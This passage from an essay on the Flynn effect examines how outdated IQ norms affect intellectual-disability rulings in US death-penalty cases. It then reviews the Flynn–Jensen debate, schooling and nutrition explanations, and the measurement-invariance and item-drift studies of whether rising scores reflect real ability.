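In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled that executing intellectually disabled people is unconstitutional because it is cruel and unusual punishment. The Court left the states to decide who counts as disabled (Congressional Research Service, *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled*, 2026). Many states use the three-part clinical definition, with an IQ cutoff at or near 70. An old norm makes a defendant's IQ look higher than it is, which makes it easier for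 the state to execute the defendant.

The Court has since dealt with a different source of error. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014) it struck down a rule under which a defendant with an IQ above 70 could present no further evidence. "Intellectual disability is a condition, not a number," the majority wrote. Courts must now allow for the standard error of measurement, which describes how much a person's score would vary by chance from one sitting to another. It depends on the test's reliability, r:

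standard error = 15 × √(1 − r)

For the WAIS-5, r is about 0.97, which gives a standard error of 2.6 points and a 95% range of about 5 points on either side of the score. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017) the Court applied the same reasoning to a man with a score of 74. Because his range of 69 to 79 included 70, the Texas court should have gone on to consider his everyday functioning.

As long as performance is rising, old norms only push scores up, while chance can push them up or down. Allowing for measurement error therefore doesn't correct for old norms, because a range of 5 points either side of an inflated score is still centered too high.

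To correct for that, one has to move the score itself:

corrected IQ = reported IQ − (points gained per year × age of the norms in years)

The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD) recommends subtracting 0.3 points from a score for each year since the test was normed. If the norms are 15 years old, a score of 73 becomes 73 − 4.5 = 68.5, which is below the cutoff. Subtracting 0.12 points a year instead gives 73 − 1.8 = 71.2, which is above it.

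According to *Review of IQ Scores Remains Part of Alabama's Standard*, an Alabama prisoner named Ferguson scored 77 on the WAIS-IV. After correction for the Flynn effect and an allowance for measurement error, his estimated IQ was between 69.4 and 78.4. The midpoint is 73.9, so the correction must have taken off about 3 points. The range would have been roughly 72.5 to 81.5 without the correction, and about 71 to 80 at the newer rate of 0.12 points a year. Both ranges are entirely above the cutoff of 70, so the reported range reached it only because the correction used a rate of 0.3.

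### Should courts correct individual scores?

The argument for correcting scores is that a cutoff of 70 stands for two standard deviations below the average of the defendant's contemporaries. A test that compares him with people from 15 years earlier is known to overstate his IQ by that standard. Without a correction, whether he is executed can also depend on which edition of the test the prison psychologist used. The DSM-5-TR, the standard American diagnostic manual, likewise tells clinicians to take the Flynn effect into account. Reynolds and colleagues, quoted by Winter and colleagues, ask what could justify using anything less than the most accurate estimate in a death-penalty case.

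Correcting a defendant's score by 0.3 points a year assumes that the test's comparison group has become outdated, which affects everyone who takes that test in that year. It doesn't assume that the defendant has become any brighter. This weakens the objection that 0.3 points is a population average and may not fit the individual defendant, although nobody knows whether it does.

A more serious difficulty is that the shift may differ at the bottom of the scale. Winter and colleagues cite a study of more than 10,000 American adolescents who took a test of abstract patterns. Scores rose by 3.5 points a decade among those with IQs above 130 but fell by 4.9 among those below 70. If that held for adults and for full Wechsler tests, courts would have to add points near the cutoff instead of subtracting them. The comparison of the WAIS-III with the WAIS-IV suggests otherwise, since low-scoring adults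 showed a gap of 3.1 points, about the same as everyone else. That evidence is much more relevant to courts because it concerns the actual tests and adults in the right range of scores, but it comes from only 49 people.

The rate has also changed. Winter and colleagues give the example of a prisoner they call Jerome D., in a state that requires a corrected IQ of 75 or below. In 2024 he scored 80 on the WAIS-IV, whose norms were then 16.5 years old. Subtracting 5 points gave 75, so he qualified. At 1.2 points a decade, he would have lost only 2 points and ended at 78, too high to qualify. The smaller correction fits better with his score of 78 in 2009, when the WAIS-IV norms were nearly new. With the full correction, his IQ seems to have dropped from 77.5 to 75 in fifteen years, while with the smaller one it stayed at 78. One man's scores can't show which correction is right, especially as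 he had taken the test before.

Winter and colleagues conclude that courts should reconsider the 3-point rule, and acknowledge that this would mean more executions. Their doubts about the cause of the smaller gain matter less for correcting old scores than for finding out whether Americans are still improving, which requires knowing whether the new mix of subtests distorted the comparison. Estimating what a person with a WAIS-IV score would have got on the WAIS-5 requires only the average gap between the two tests, which is 1.9 points whatever the cause. The sensible correction for an old score is therefore the measured gap between that edition and its successor, in proportion to the time elapsed. That gap was 8 points for the original WISC in 1972 and about 2 for the WAIS-IV in 2023.

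Retesting the defendant on current norms avoids the problem and is better where possible. But the law requires the disability to date from childhood, and a new test can't show how the defendant would have scored as a child. A defendant on death row also has a strong reason to score low on a new test.

It is hard to say how often judges now correct scores. Winter and colleagues write that federal and state courts have "typically" applied the correction since 2002. In the title of their 2010 article, Reynolds and colleagues called failure to apply it "standard practice of today maybe", which suggests that the correction was far from routine then.

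### What the Supreme Court has said since

The Supreme Court had a chance to say more in the case of Joseph Smith, whom an Alabama jury convicted of murder in 1998. Smith's five IQ scores were 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. A federal trial judge called it a close case, looked at both his scores and how he coped with daily life, and found him intellectually disabled. Alabama appealed, and the justices agreed to consider whether and how courts may weigh the combined effect of several scores.

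The U.S. Supreme Court left the question unanswered. On 21 May it dismissed *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) as a case it should not have taken. The Court split 5–4, and the dismissal lets the ruling in Smith's favour stand (Dwyer, 2026, *Supreme Court narrowly spares 'intellectually disabled' murderer from execution*). A month later the Court refused to hear the appeal of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner. He will probably be executed, even though experts for both the defence and the state had found him ineligible for execution (Totenberg, 2026, *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case*).

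None of the opinions in Smith's case mentions the Flynn effect, so whether to correct for old norms remains a matter for the states and the lower courts. The justices did disagree about combining scores, which is relevant to that question. Justice Sotomayor, agreeing with the dismissal, wrote that no expert at Smith's hearing had combined his scores by any formula and that no legislature or appeals court seemed to require one. Justice Alito, dissenting, thought that courts could use any sound method, and suggested a composite score, the median, or an expert's judgment of where the scores cluster.

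Smith's median is 74. The composite comes out slightly lower, because scoring in the mid-70s on five different tests is rarer than doing so on one. If the tests correlate at about 0.9, the standard formula gives

100 − (25 + 26 + 28 + 22 + 26) / √(5 + 20 × 0.9) = 73.5

The numbers in the first bracket are the distances of his five scores from 100. The AAIDD told the Court, similarly, that when several scores all lie near the boundary, the true score may be lower than any of them. (It attributed this to regression to the mean, which is odd, since regression to the mean normally moves an estimate *towards* 100.)

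The main reason to combine scores is that it reduces random error, but it doesn't reduce an error that all the scores share. If the norms behind five scores were ten years old on average, correcting for their age would lower the composite from 73.5 to 70.5 at the AAIDD's rate, or to 72.3 at the newer one. A court that used the uncorrected composite would have a narrower range than before around a number that was still too high, and would be more confident that the defendant was above the cutoff.

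Old norms and practice can both make a test overestimate someone's intelligence. Alito wrote that there is "no reason why" a test would do this, while anxiety, lack of sleep and deliberate failure all lower a score. He also argued that a person's higher scores are therefore probably the more accurate ones. As an example of practice, Winter and colleagues describe a death-row prisoner, Justin C., who took seven Wechsler tests. He scored 72 at the age of ten and a half, 76 nine months later, 87 at twelve and a half, and 73 after twelve years without testing.

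## Did people become more intelligent or only better at the tests?

Practice can raise a prisoner's IQ score by ten points without making him more intelligent, and psychologists have argued since the 1980s over whether something similar happened to whole nations. Neither Flynn nor Jensen, the two main opponents in this debate, believed that people had become as much more intelligent as the scores implied. Flynn at first took this as proof that IQ tests don't measure intelligence. Jensen thought the tests do measure it at any one time, but that something other than g had raised the scores.

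### Flynn's argument of 1987

Flynn's early argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. IQ scores rose by 15 to 20 points in a generation, which is about 30 years.

2. If IQ tests measure intelligence, a rise of that size would show up in achievement and in daily life.

3. It did not show up.

4. So the tests measure something that goes along with intelligence but has only a weak causal link to it. Flynn called this abstract problem-solving ability.

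The military data from Europe and Israel made the first premise hard to dispute. The second is easier to judge knowing how large the effects should have been. Neisser (1997), in *Rising Scores on Intelligence Tests*, calculated that American children of 1997 would average about 120 on the norms of 1932. About a quarter of them would score above 130, which psychologists call "very superior", ten times the share in 1932. Flynn wrote that, given such figures, dozens of nations should be enjoying "a cultural renaissance too great to be overlooked".

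By the norms of 1982, almost 40% of the Dutch men tested in 1952 had IQs below 75. Jensen had written that a person with an IQ of 75 may be a keen baseball fan and still be vague about the rules and unsure how many players make up a team. Flynn asks whether that many Dutch men were really unable to understand football.

Flynn's favourite example is a Dutch teacher with an IQ of 110 who taught from 1952 to 1982, while scores on Raven's matrices rose by 20 points. If the higher scores meant higher intelligence, she was brighter than 75% of her senior pupils in 1952, their equal by 1967, and less bright than three quarters of them by 1982. Flynn doubts that this happened to Dutch teachers. He contrasts it with height, because he could see that his students were becoming taller than he was.

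The example assumes that a senior class is a cross-section of the population. Pupils now stay at school much longer than their parents did, so the senior classes of 1952 were presumably more select than those of 1982, which would have hidden part of any real rise from the teacher. She had also been accumulating knowledge for thirty years, so her pupils could seem ignorant to her even if they solved puzzles faster than she did.

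### The missing gains at school

School results are better evidence for the third premise than anyone's impressions. From the late 1950s to the late 1970s, American IQs kept rising while average scores fell on the SAT, the American college admissions test. It seemed absurd to Flynn that pupils could be getting so much brighter while learning no more, or even less.

The SAT is poor evidence of whether people became more intelligent, because only pupils who hope to go to college take it. If more weaker pupils start to take it, the average falls even if nobody has got worse. Other researchers later used data from elementary schools to dispute the decline, though Flynn notes that none of them proposed an improvement nearly as large as the IQ gains.

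The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of pupils across the United States, largely avoids this problem. Flynn converted its results into IQ points. The last column of the table shows how much IQ would have risen over the same years at 0.3 points a year.

| Subject and period | Gain, 4th and 8th grades | Gain, 12th grade | Expected rise in IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, 1971–2002 | almost 4 | almost none | about 9 |
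| Mathematics, 1973–2000 | almost 7 | none | about 8 |

The younger pupils' mathematics scores rose almost as much as IQ scores, which seems to me the best evidence in the school data that something real had improved. No school subject depends on intelligence alone, so even a genuine 8-point rise in intelligence should produce a somewhat smaller rise in mathematics. What happened to the gains by the age of 17 is harder to explain. Flynn guesses that children now learn to calculate earlier but reason about mathematics no better than their parents did, and that this holds them back once the work gets harder.

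The IQ tests themselves contain a similar contrast. These are Flynn's figures for American gains between 1947 and 2002:

| Test | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Raven's matrices (estimated) | 27.5 |
| Similarities | 24 |
| Full-scale IQ on the WISC | 18 |
| Arithmetic | 4 |
| Information | 2 |

On the whole, the closer a test comes to what schools teach, the less people improved on it. The WISC's subtests include Similarities, which asks what two things have in common; Information, which tests general knowledge; and Arithmetic. Vocabulary scores rose about as little as Arithmetic scores. There are exceptions, such as the substantial vocabulary gains in German-speaking countries. The Raven's figure is rough because American data on that test are scarce and Flynn used data from other countries.

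### Jensen and the purest tests of g

Jensen could accept most of this evidence and still defend the tests. *The g Factor* (Jensen, 1998) argues that g is what makes mental tests useful for prediction. The correlation between g and success at work is typically 0.40 to 0.50, compared with 0.10 to 0.15 for years of education, and childhood IQ correlates at about 0.70 with occupational level in later adulthood. If g had risen by 20 points, workplaces should therefore have been transformed. According to Flynn, Jensen sometimes took the absence of such changes to show that g could not have risen.

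Jensen explained how a good test could mislead in this way by comparing it to measuring height from shadows. At a given hour, the taller person has the longer shadow, so shadows rank people accurately. But somebody who compared the parents' shadows at noon with the children's late in the afternoon would wrongly conclude that the children were much taller. IQ might likewise rank people well within a generation but be a poor way to compare generations.

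Jensen also had a way to check whether a rise in g explained the gains. A subtest's g loading is its correlation with g. If only g had risen, the subtests with the highest loadings should have gained most. Similarities and Information have nearly the same loading, yet the gain on Similarities was 12 times as large. According to Armstrong and Woodley (2013), most studies find either no correlation between gains and g loadings or a mildly negative one. Jensen therefore called the gains "hollow".

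Flynn replied that Jensen had described Raven's and the Wechsler tests as almost pure measures of g. If scores on such tests rise by 15 or 18 points, then on the face of it g has risen too, and anyone who denies this has to explain how one generation can outscore another by so much without having more g. If no one can explain it, and the achievements that higher g should produce are still missing, then the theory that equates g with real-world mental ability is in doubt. Jensen can't resolve this by defining g as whatever produces real-world ability, because that is the claim in dispute.

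This seems right. The shadow analogy rescues the theory only if somebody can name the factor that corresponds to the angle of the sun. But Flynn did not think he had refuted Jensen. He compared the gains to oddities astronomers noticed in Newton's theory. One of them, the failure to see the nearer stars shift as the earth moves, turned out to be harmless, because the stars were too far away for the instruments of the day to detect the shift. Another, a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, eventually led to Einstein's theory of gravity.

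"Hollow" is also a stronger word than Jensen's check justifies. Flynn, te Nijenhuis and Metzen (2014), in *The g beyond Spearman's g*, applied the same check to score differences between healthy people and people with various impairments. *To g or Not to g?* takes up their argument, though it finds gains out of proportion to g loadings on most WISC subtests. The harm from iodine deficiency, fetal alcohol syndrome or a brain injury doesn't follow g loadings closely either, and nobody calls that harm hollow, so a gain can fail Jensen's check and still matter a great deal.

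The psychologist Eric Turkheimer objected to the concept of g in a 2007 Cato Unbound debate introduced under the title *About this Issue*. If there were two unrelated abilities and every mental test drew on some mixture of them, people who did well on one test would still tend to do well on the others, because the tests would draw on the same abilities. A statistician can always calculate the single dimension that accounts for most of this overlap and name it g, but that dimension is a convenience, like a line of longitude. If Turkheimer is right, one of the two abilities could rise while the other stayed the same, and whether "intelligence" had risen would depend on how much weight a person gave to each.

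### Scientific spectacles

By 2007 Flynn had come to a similar view. He thought it was a mistake to ask whether IQ gains are intelligence gains, because the question assumes that all mental skills rise together or not at all, when some had risen enormously and others had hardly changed.

Flynn's main example is a question in the style of the Similarities subtest: what do dogs and rabbits have in common? A boy in 1900, Flynn says, would have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while a boy today says that both are mammals. Only the modern answer earns full marks, and the older one earns none. Few people in 1900 cared about such classifications, because they were concerned with what a thing was good for. Modern schooling and work then taught people to look at the world through what Flynn calls "scientific spectacles". They learned to sort things into abstract categories, which raises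 scores on Similarities, and to use logic on symbols that stand for nothing in particular, which raises scores on Raven's. Neither habit does much for vocabulary or general knowledge.

People who are good at one of these skills tend to be good at the others, yet the skills can rise separately. Flynn explains this with an analogy from athletics. People with springy legs do well at both sprinting and the high jump, so results in the two events correlate. But if a generation of young people found sprinting romantic and the high jump dull, sprint times would improve and jumps would not. You could not predict this from the correlation between the two events at any one time.

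Linda Gottfredson, a defender of g who took part in the same debate, objected that the account rests mostly on analogies of this kind. She accused Flynn of guessing what a subtest measures from how its questions look. Psychologists once assumed that verbal tests would predict reading and arithmetic tests would predict mathematics, but any test with a high g loading turned out to predict both about equally well. Flynn told doubters to take the Similarities subtest and read the scoring rules. Doing so shows what earns marks, but not that classifying is a separate skill.

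Flynn also cites American schools that have taught children Raven's-style puzzles since about 1990 in the hope of improving their mathematics. He thinks they are wasting their time, since Raven's scores have soared and Arithmetic scores have not. The comparison is suggestive, but most of the period it covers came before the schools began teaching the puzzles. In *What Is Intelligence*, Flynn warns readers to distinguish the claims he has evidence for from those to which he lends "only plausibility". Nobody can go back and give the Similarities test to the children of 1900, so his "scientific spectacles" explanation rests largely on plausibility.

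### Familiarity and guessing

A more mundane explanation is that people got used to tests, as Tuddenham had already suggested for the American recruits. Neisser asks how many more generations people can keep using this explanation.

Researchers usually measure the effect of familiarity by giving people the same test twice. Children who retake a test usually gain 5 or 6 points, and Neisser treats this as an upper limit on what familiarity could contribute. The true limit could be higher, because a childhood full of quizzes and puzzle books gives more practice than one extra sitting. Still, Dutch scores rose about 20 points on a test that each young man normally took only once, at his army medical. The pattern of gains across subtests also fits the familiarity explanation only loosely. Armstrong and Woodley report that practice helps significantly more on the subtests with the lowest g loadings,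 whereas the generational gains show that tendency weakly or not at all.

Guessing could also have raised scores, if people once left hard items blank and later learned to guess. The Dutch results limit how much this can explain. Raven's puzzles offer six or eight possible answers. Suppose, as the most favourable case for guessing, that the recruits of 1952 left every unsolved puzzle blank and those of 1982 guessed at all of them. With eight choices, a man who could solve 23 of the 40 puzzles would get about two more right by luck and score above 24, the mark Flynn used. A man who could solve only 20 would usually still fall short. Guessing would therefore mainly help men who could solve 22, 23 or 24. The share of men above the mark rose from 31% to 82%, and guessing could account for that only if about half of all recruits in 1952 had scored 22, 23 or 24.

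Guessing doesn't help with Similarities either, because the questions aren't multiple choice. Broader familiarity with tests is harder to rule out. A child in 1900 may have known that dogs and rabbits both bear live young but misjudged which answer the examiner wanted. Learning that examiners prefer categories to uses might count as a new habit of thought or as a trick for passing tests, so the spectacles explanation and the familiarity explanation are hard to tell apart here.

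Flynn argues against another popular explanation for the gains, that television and computer games prepared people for visual tests like Raven's. He points out that Raven's scores were already rising fast before television, and that the gains were equally striking on Similarities, which is purely verbal.

### Schooling and nutrition

If people became more able, the best-supported cause is schooling. Some of the evidence comes from a natural experiment in Virginia, where several counties closed their public schools in the 1960s to avoid racial integration, and only white children had private schools to go to. The black children who got no formal education lost about 6 IQ points a year.

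Norway provides cleaner evidence because its government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different districts, essentially at random, between 1955 and 1972. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a study that used these differences in timing to compare the military test scores of more than 100,000 young men. An extra year of school added 3.7 IQ points on average. A meta-analysis of 42 data sets, summarised in *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*, puts the benefit at 1 to 5 points a year, depending on the method. The effect shrinks as pupils get older. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* estimates gains of 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education and 1.20 for a year of higher education, but treats the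 last as doubtful.

Schools also improve scores on puzzles they don't teach. Sorel Cahan and Nora Cohen tested some 10,000 children in Jerusalem and used the cutoff date for starting school to separate the effect of a year of school from that of a year of age. School mattered more than age for verbal and numerical tests, and it contributed less to Raven's. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) used a similar design with 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found effects on working memory and reasoning as well as knowledge.

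Longer schooling probably doesn't account for the whole rise. If sons had three more years of school than their fathers, an effect of 2 to 4 points a year would give them 6 to 12 points, but Dutch men gained about 20. Flynn also found almost the full gain among Dutch recruits within each level of education, which counts heavily against longer schooling as the main cause. When education expands, the ablest people in each level tend to move up to the next, where they are often below average, so the averages within levels should if anything have fallen. Young American children's scores also kept rising after the 1930s, even though elementary school was already universal by then.

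It is also somewhat unclear what schooling improves. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that it may raise reasoning scores partly by teaching useful strategies and test-taking skills. Flynn rejected the idea that teaching could produce only an inferior substitute for g. He argued that if schools improve general problem-solving, they have taught g, and the missing achievements are as puzzling as before.

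Richard Lynn attributed at least 15 points of the gain over 50 years to better nutrition. People in industrial countries have grown taller by more than a centimetre a decade, and their heads have grown too. Lynn concluded that larger brains had made people more intelligent, which would make the gains entirely genuine. Flynn replied that Dutch children born during the wartime famine should then have scored lower than those born after it, but that the change in diet had no visible effect on the scores. He added that some European countries gained two or three standard deviations in height over a century or two. If intelligence had risen as much, the average Dutchman of 1864 would have had an IQ of 65 by modern standards. The famine is a good objection to Lynn. The height argument only rules out the view that brains improved as much as bodies did, and better food could still have had a smaller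 effect on intelligence.

Long-term studies in poorer countries are consistent with such a benefit. *Early-life stature, preschool cognitive development, schooling attainment, and cognitive functioning in adulthood* followed children in Brazil, Guatemala, the Philippines and South Africa. Height early in life, a rough sign of health and diet, predicted adult IQ less well once the researchers adjusted for schooling, and the link remained significant in only three of the eight groups of men and women. Schooling predicted adult IQ more consistently, but part of that link may exist because abler children tend to stay in school longer.

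Better nutrition and medical care help people less when they are already well fed and healthy. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* mentions these diminishing returns as a possible reason why score gains have slowed since the 1980s.

### What would a real gain have changed?

Each side needed to say in advance what a real gain in intelligence would change outside the test. Jensen had made one clear prediction, that Raven's scores would hold steady, and it failed. After that, he and Flynn could draw opposite conclusions about the tests from the same rise in scores and flat school results.

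One way to look for an answer is to measure everyday competence. The Vineland scale rates how well people communicate, get on with others and look after themselves. Flynn reports that children tested in the 2000s did no better on communication or social skills than children tested in 1984, and did worse on daily living. The lower daily living scores are partly due to the scale, which still included questions about sewing and hemming clothes. The comparison also covers little more than 20 years, in which IQ would have risen by only 6 or 7 points, so it provides little evidence about the much larger gains since 1900.

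Flynn proposed judging each skill by what it allows people to do. Somebody with a vocabulary of 500 words could not read a serious novel in 1900 and can't read one now, so a vocabulary score means roughly the same thing in both years. For Similarities and Raven's, he suggested a ladder that runs from elementary algebra through formal logic to university science. On this view, a real gain should put more people on the higher rungs. But Flynn assumed the link between the test items and the ladder without measuring it.

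Gottfredson wanted a physical measure such as reaction time, which, unlike IQ, has a true zero and equal units, so researchers could compare generations directly. Flynn thought that researchers could learn nothing about the brain's speed or quality from such times, and said that one could just as well measure on an absolute scale how many beans people can stuff up their noses. Whether or not he was right, the comparison also requires old measurements. Gottfredson thought that the Flynn effect "might have been explained long ago" if psychologists had had them.

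## How can one check that a test still measures the same thing?

Many scores from intelligence tests taken in 1950 survive, often broken down by subtest and sometimes by question. Psychometricians use these records to check for measurement invariance, which means that equally able people have the same expected score no matter when they take the test. If invariance holds, a rise in scores means a rise in whatever the test measures.

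### What a rise in ability predicts

The usual check starts from a simple model of a subtest score:

score = intercept + loading × latent ability + error

The intercept is the expected score of someone whose latent ability is zero, and researchers usually set zero at the average of the earliest group. The loading is how many points the score rises for each extra point of ability. Error covers everything else, including luck, tiredness and any skill that only this subtest requires. The test is invariant between two years if the intercepts and loadings are the same in both, so that only the people differ.

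Suppose that two subtests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.4 on a shared ability, and that the average level of that ability rises by 5 points. The average score should rise by 0.8 × 5 = 4 points on the first subtest and by 0.4 × 5 = 2 points on the second. If people instead gained 9 points and 1 point, something other than the shared ability has changed, because a rise of any size in that ability alone would make the first gain twice the second.

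How much the shared ability changed is another matter. All four rows of this table lead to gains of 9 and 1:

| Rise in shared ability | Other change, first subtest | Other change, second subtest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +9 | +1 |
| 2.5 | +7 | 0 |
| 5 | +5 | −1 |
| 11.25 | 0 | −3.5 |

To choose between the rows, a researcher has to assume that at least one subtest still works as it did. Trusting the second subtest gives a rise of 2.5 points, and trusting the first gives 11.25. So a failed check shows that the change in scores is not purely a change in ability. It doesn't show that ability stood still. (More subtests help. If nine out of ten rise in proportion to their loadings, the tenth is probably the one that changed.)

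Researchers work out the loadings from correlations between subtests. If they put ability and all the subtests on scales with the same spread, the correlation between two subtests equals the product of their loadings. With a third subtest whose loading is 0.6, the three correlations are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Working backwards from the correlations recovers the first loading:

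√(0.32 × 0.48 / 0.24) = 0.8

These correlations describe differences between people tested in the same year. The invariance check asks whether the differences between years follow the same pattern.

Jensen's check of gains against g loadings is a rougher version of the same idea, and it can miss a large bias. Suppose that ability rises by 5 points and that people also learn to guess, which adds 3 points to each of the three subtests. The gains are then 7, 6 and 5 instead of 4, 3 and 2. Their correlation with the loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 is still 1, although half of the total gain came from guessing. These gains would fail the invariance check, because the first loading is twice the third but the first gain is not twice the third.

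### Comparing the models step by step

In practice, researchers fit a series of models to the scores of both cohorts, each stricter than the one before.

1. Same structure. The same subtests must go together in both cohorts, but the loadings and intercepts may differ.

2. Same loadings. A point of ability must be worth the same number of score points in both years. Jensen's shadows would fail here, since an extra centimetre of height adds more shadow late in the day than at noon.

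3. Same intercepts. Now only the people's ability may differ between the cohorts. The gains of 9 and 1 fail at this step. Psychometricians call the failure uniform bias, because it adds the same number of points to everyone's score, whatever their ability.

4. Same error variance. Scores must scatter around the model's predictions as widely in one year as in the other.

Each new restriction can only leave the fit unchanged or make it worse, so researchers test whether it gets worse by more than chance would explain. The result depends heavily on sample size, so a serious bias can go unnoticed with 200 people, and a trivial one is statistically significant with 500,000 conscripts. Researchers therefore also use measures of fit that depend less on sample size, and judge them against conventional cutoffs, which are rules of thumb.

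### Dutch, Norwegian and American scores

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, applied this check to five data sets. Three were new Dutch data sets: the Wechsler adult test from 1967 to 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 to 1995, and a children's intelligence test from 1982 to 1993. The other two were previously published, from Estonia and Denmark. They concluded that measurement invariance across cohorts was untenable. Some subtests showed uniform bias and others did not.

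So a Dutch adult of 1967 and an equally able one of 1999 could expect different scores on some of the same subtests. Flynn and Jensen both commented on drafts of the paper, and the result doesn't fully favor either of them. It supports Jensen's suspicion that something besides g had raised the scores, but it also makes it harder to know how much g itself rose or fell. Researchers can't run this check on the famous Dutch conscript data, because a factor model needs several subtests and the conscripts' Raven's results are a single total. They would need the conscripts' answers to the individual puzzles.

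Norway has better data. Its armed forces have given male conscripts the same test since 1954, with sections on figure matrices (similar to Raven's), word similarities and mathematical reasoning. Nearly every young man took it between 1957 and 2008, according to a summary of *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) on a test company's forum. The paper found that the general factor could not account for the changes in these scores. The rise up to 1993 came mainly from the matrices, and the later fall mainly from the word and mathematics sections.

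One set of skills improved, and later a different set declined, so it is misleading to say that Norwegians grew brighter until 1993 and then duller.

Three subtests are not many, though, for a claim about general ability. They have only three correlations between them, and a single factor has three loadings to adjust, so it can reproduce practically any set of positive correlations exactly. The first step of the procedure therefore can't really fail. The later steps can, but with only three subtests there is a lot of room for argument over which of them to trust. Nordmo and colleagues have good evidence that a change in general ability alone can't explain the trends, but weaker evidence that general ability didn't change at all.

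The matrices section also measures able recruits imprecisely, according to *Large-Scale Item-Level Analysis of the Figural Matrices Test* (Helland-Riise, Norrøne and Andersson, 2024), which urges caution about earlier studies that used the Norwegian scores. A low ceiling can distort an invariance check even if every question works exactly as before. The check assumes that scores rise in a straight line with ability, but the line flattens near the maximum score. If more people in a later cohort score near the maximum, an extra point of ability will seem to raise scores less in that cohort, and the loading will appear to have changed.

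*To g or Not to g?*, by Giangrande and colleagues, analyzed 11 subtests taken by American children in the Louisville Twin Study. The children were tested between the ages of 7 and 15, and 87% of them took a test at two or more ages. The researchers modeled date of birth as affecting the general factor, then added a direct effect on one subtest. If the direct effect is zero, children born later gained exactly as much on that subtest as the general factor predicts. The researchers repeated this for each subtest, and did the same for the change from one edition of the test to the next.

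Eight of the 11 subtests departed from the prediction in one way or the other. These are the statistically significant direct effects of date of birth, converted to IQ points:

| Subtest | Gain per decade beyond the prediction |
|---|---|
| Coding | +3.3 |
| Picture Arrangement | +3.2 |
| Picture Completion | +1.2 |
| Block Design | +1.1 |
| Similarities | −1.1 |
| Information | −1.9 |
| Vocabulary | −3.3 |

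The effect for Block Design is no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. The first four subtests are non-verbal and the last three are verbal. The general factor rose 3.1 points a decade, and Vocabulary, for example, lagged it by about the same amount.

In this case, gains were out of proportion to g loadings, yet the estimate of g still went up. The estimate of 3.1 points comes from a version of the model that assumes all subtests gain in proportion to their loadings, and in effect it averages over the rows of the earlier table. Each of the other runs allowed one subtest to deviate from this pattern and assumed that the remaining ten followed it, even though most of them had failed in their own runs. The model also fit poorly overall, reaching about 0.62 on a common measure for which the conventional target is 0.95. The split between verbal and non-verbal subtests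 is probably more reliable than the size of any one entry.

The Louisville scores also cast some doubt on the contrast between Similarities and Information that was important to Flynn and Jensen. Flynn's figures for 1947 to 2002 show gains of about 4.4 points a decade on Similarities and 0.4 on Information. When Giangrande and colleagues compared children by date of birth, the gains were 3.6 and 2.0 points, each with a standard error of about 1. The large gap appears mainly in comparisons between editions. At age 8, Similarities scores fell by nearly 9 points with each new edition, and Information scores by about 1. Scores on Digit Span, which involves repeating strings of digits, rose at ages 12 and 15 when a new edition came in. The new questions may have been easier, which would hide a gain when the two editions are compared.

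The study lists nine earlier studies that also found gains inconsistent with g, and two that did not. It does not establish whether the individual questions stayed equally hard, because the archive does not include answers to individual questions.

### When the questions get harder by themselves

A test question can become harder or easier over time for people of the same ability, even if its wording doesn't change. This is called item drift. For example, a vocabulary question becomes harder when the word falls out of use, and a question about a public figure becomes harder as that person is forgotten.

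Drift in the difficulty of questions can hide a real gain in ability. Suppose a test has 40 questions, all of difficulty 0, and the people taking it have an average ability of 0. By the item response formula with a discrimination of 1, an average person has a 50% chance on each question and gets 20 right. Twenty years later, average ability has risen to 0.25, but half of the questions have drifted to a difficulty of 0.5. An average person now has a 56% chance on each unchanged question and a 44% chance on each of the others, and still gets 20 right, so comparing only the totals would miss the gain.

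Something like this seems to have happened in France. In 2015 Dutton and Lynn reported that a recent sample scored below the 1999 norms of the WAIS-III. They concluded that French intelligence was declining and argued that the cause was biological. Gonthier, Grégoire and Besançon (2021), in *No negative Flynn effect in France*, reanalysed the data and found a significant decline only on subtests that depend mainly on cultural knowledge. A second sample gave the same result, with steady scores on the other subtests. In the five subtests that had declined, about a quarter of the questions were significantly harder for recent test takers than for equally able people in the norm sample. The more a subtest depended on French culture, the more its scores had fallen, with a correlation of 0.95.

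The questions about words and facts in a test from 1999 cover only what its writers considered worth knowing in 1999. A later generation gets no credit for what it has learned in place of what it has forgotten, so it is at a disadvantage even if it knows just as much. One could object that people who know fewer of those words and facts really have lost something. Whether that loss counts as a decline depends on whether the test is supposed to measure knowledge of a particular culture or the ability to acquire knowledge. Dutton and Lynn's biological explanation requires the test to measure the ability to acquire knowledge.

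*Flynn effects are biased by differential item functioning over time* (Gonthier and Grégoire, 2022) compares the French adult tests of 1989, 1999 and 2009, using only the questions that appeared in more than one edition in the same or nearly the same form. More than half of these questions had become harder or easier for people of the same ability. Most of the shifts were small, but together they masked a rise in ability between 1989 and 2009. Verbal subtests tended to get harder, while Block Design and Matrix Reasoning, two of the main non-verbal subtests, got easier.

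The drift on the non-verbal subtests had the opposite effect, making gains look bigger than they were. If similar drift occurred in other countries, some of the difference between verbal and non-verbal gains would come from drift in the questions. The shared questions are also a biased sample, because publishers tend to drop questions that have stopped working well, and drift may have been worse among those.

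To detect drift, researchers match people from different years who did equally well on the other questions, then check whether the question being tested has become harder. This method works only if some questions have kept the same difficulty. In the item response formula, the chance of a right answer depends only on ability minus difficulty, so no analysis of the answers could distinguish a 0.5 rise in every question's difficulty from a 0.5 fall in everyone's ability.

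### When the examiners get stricter

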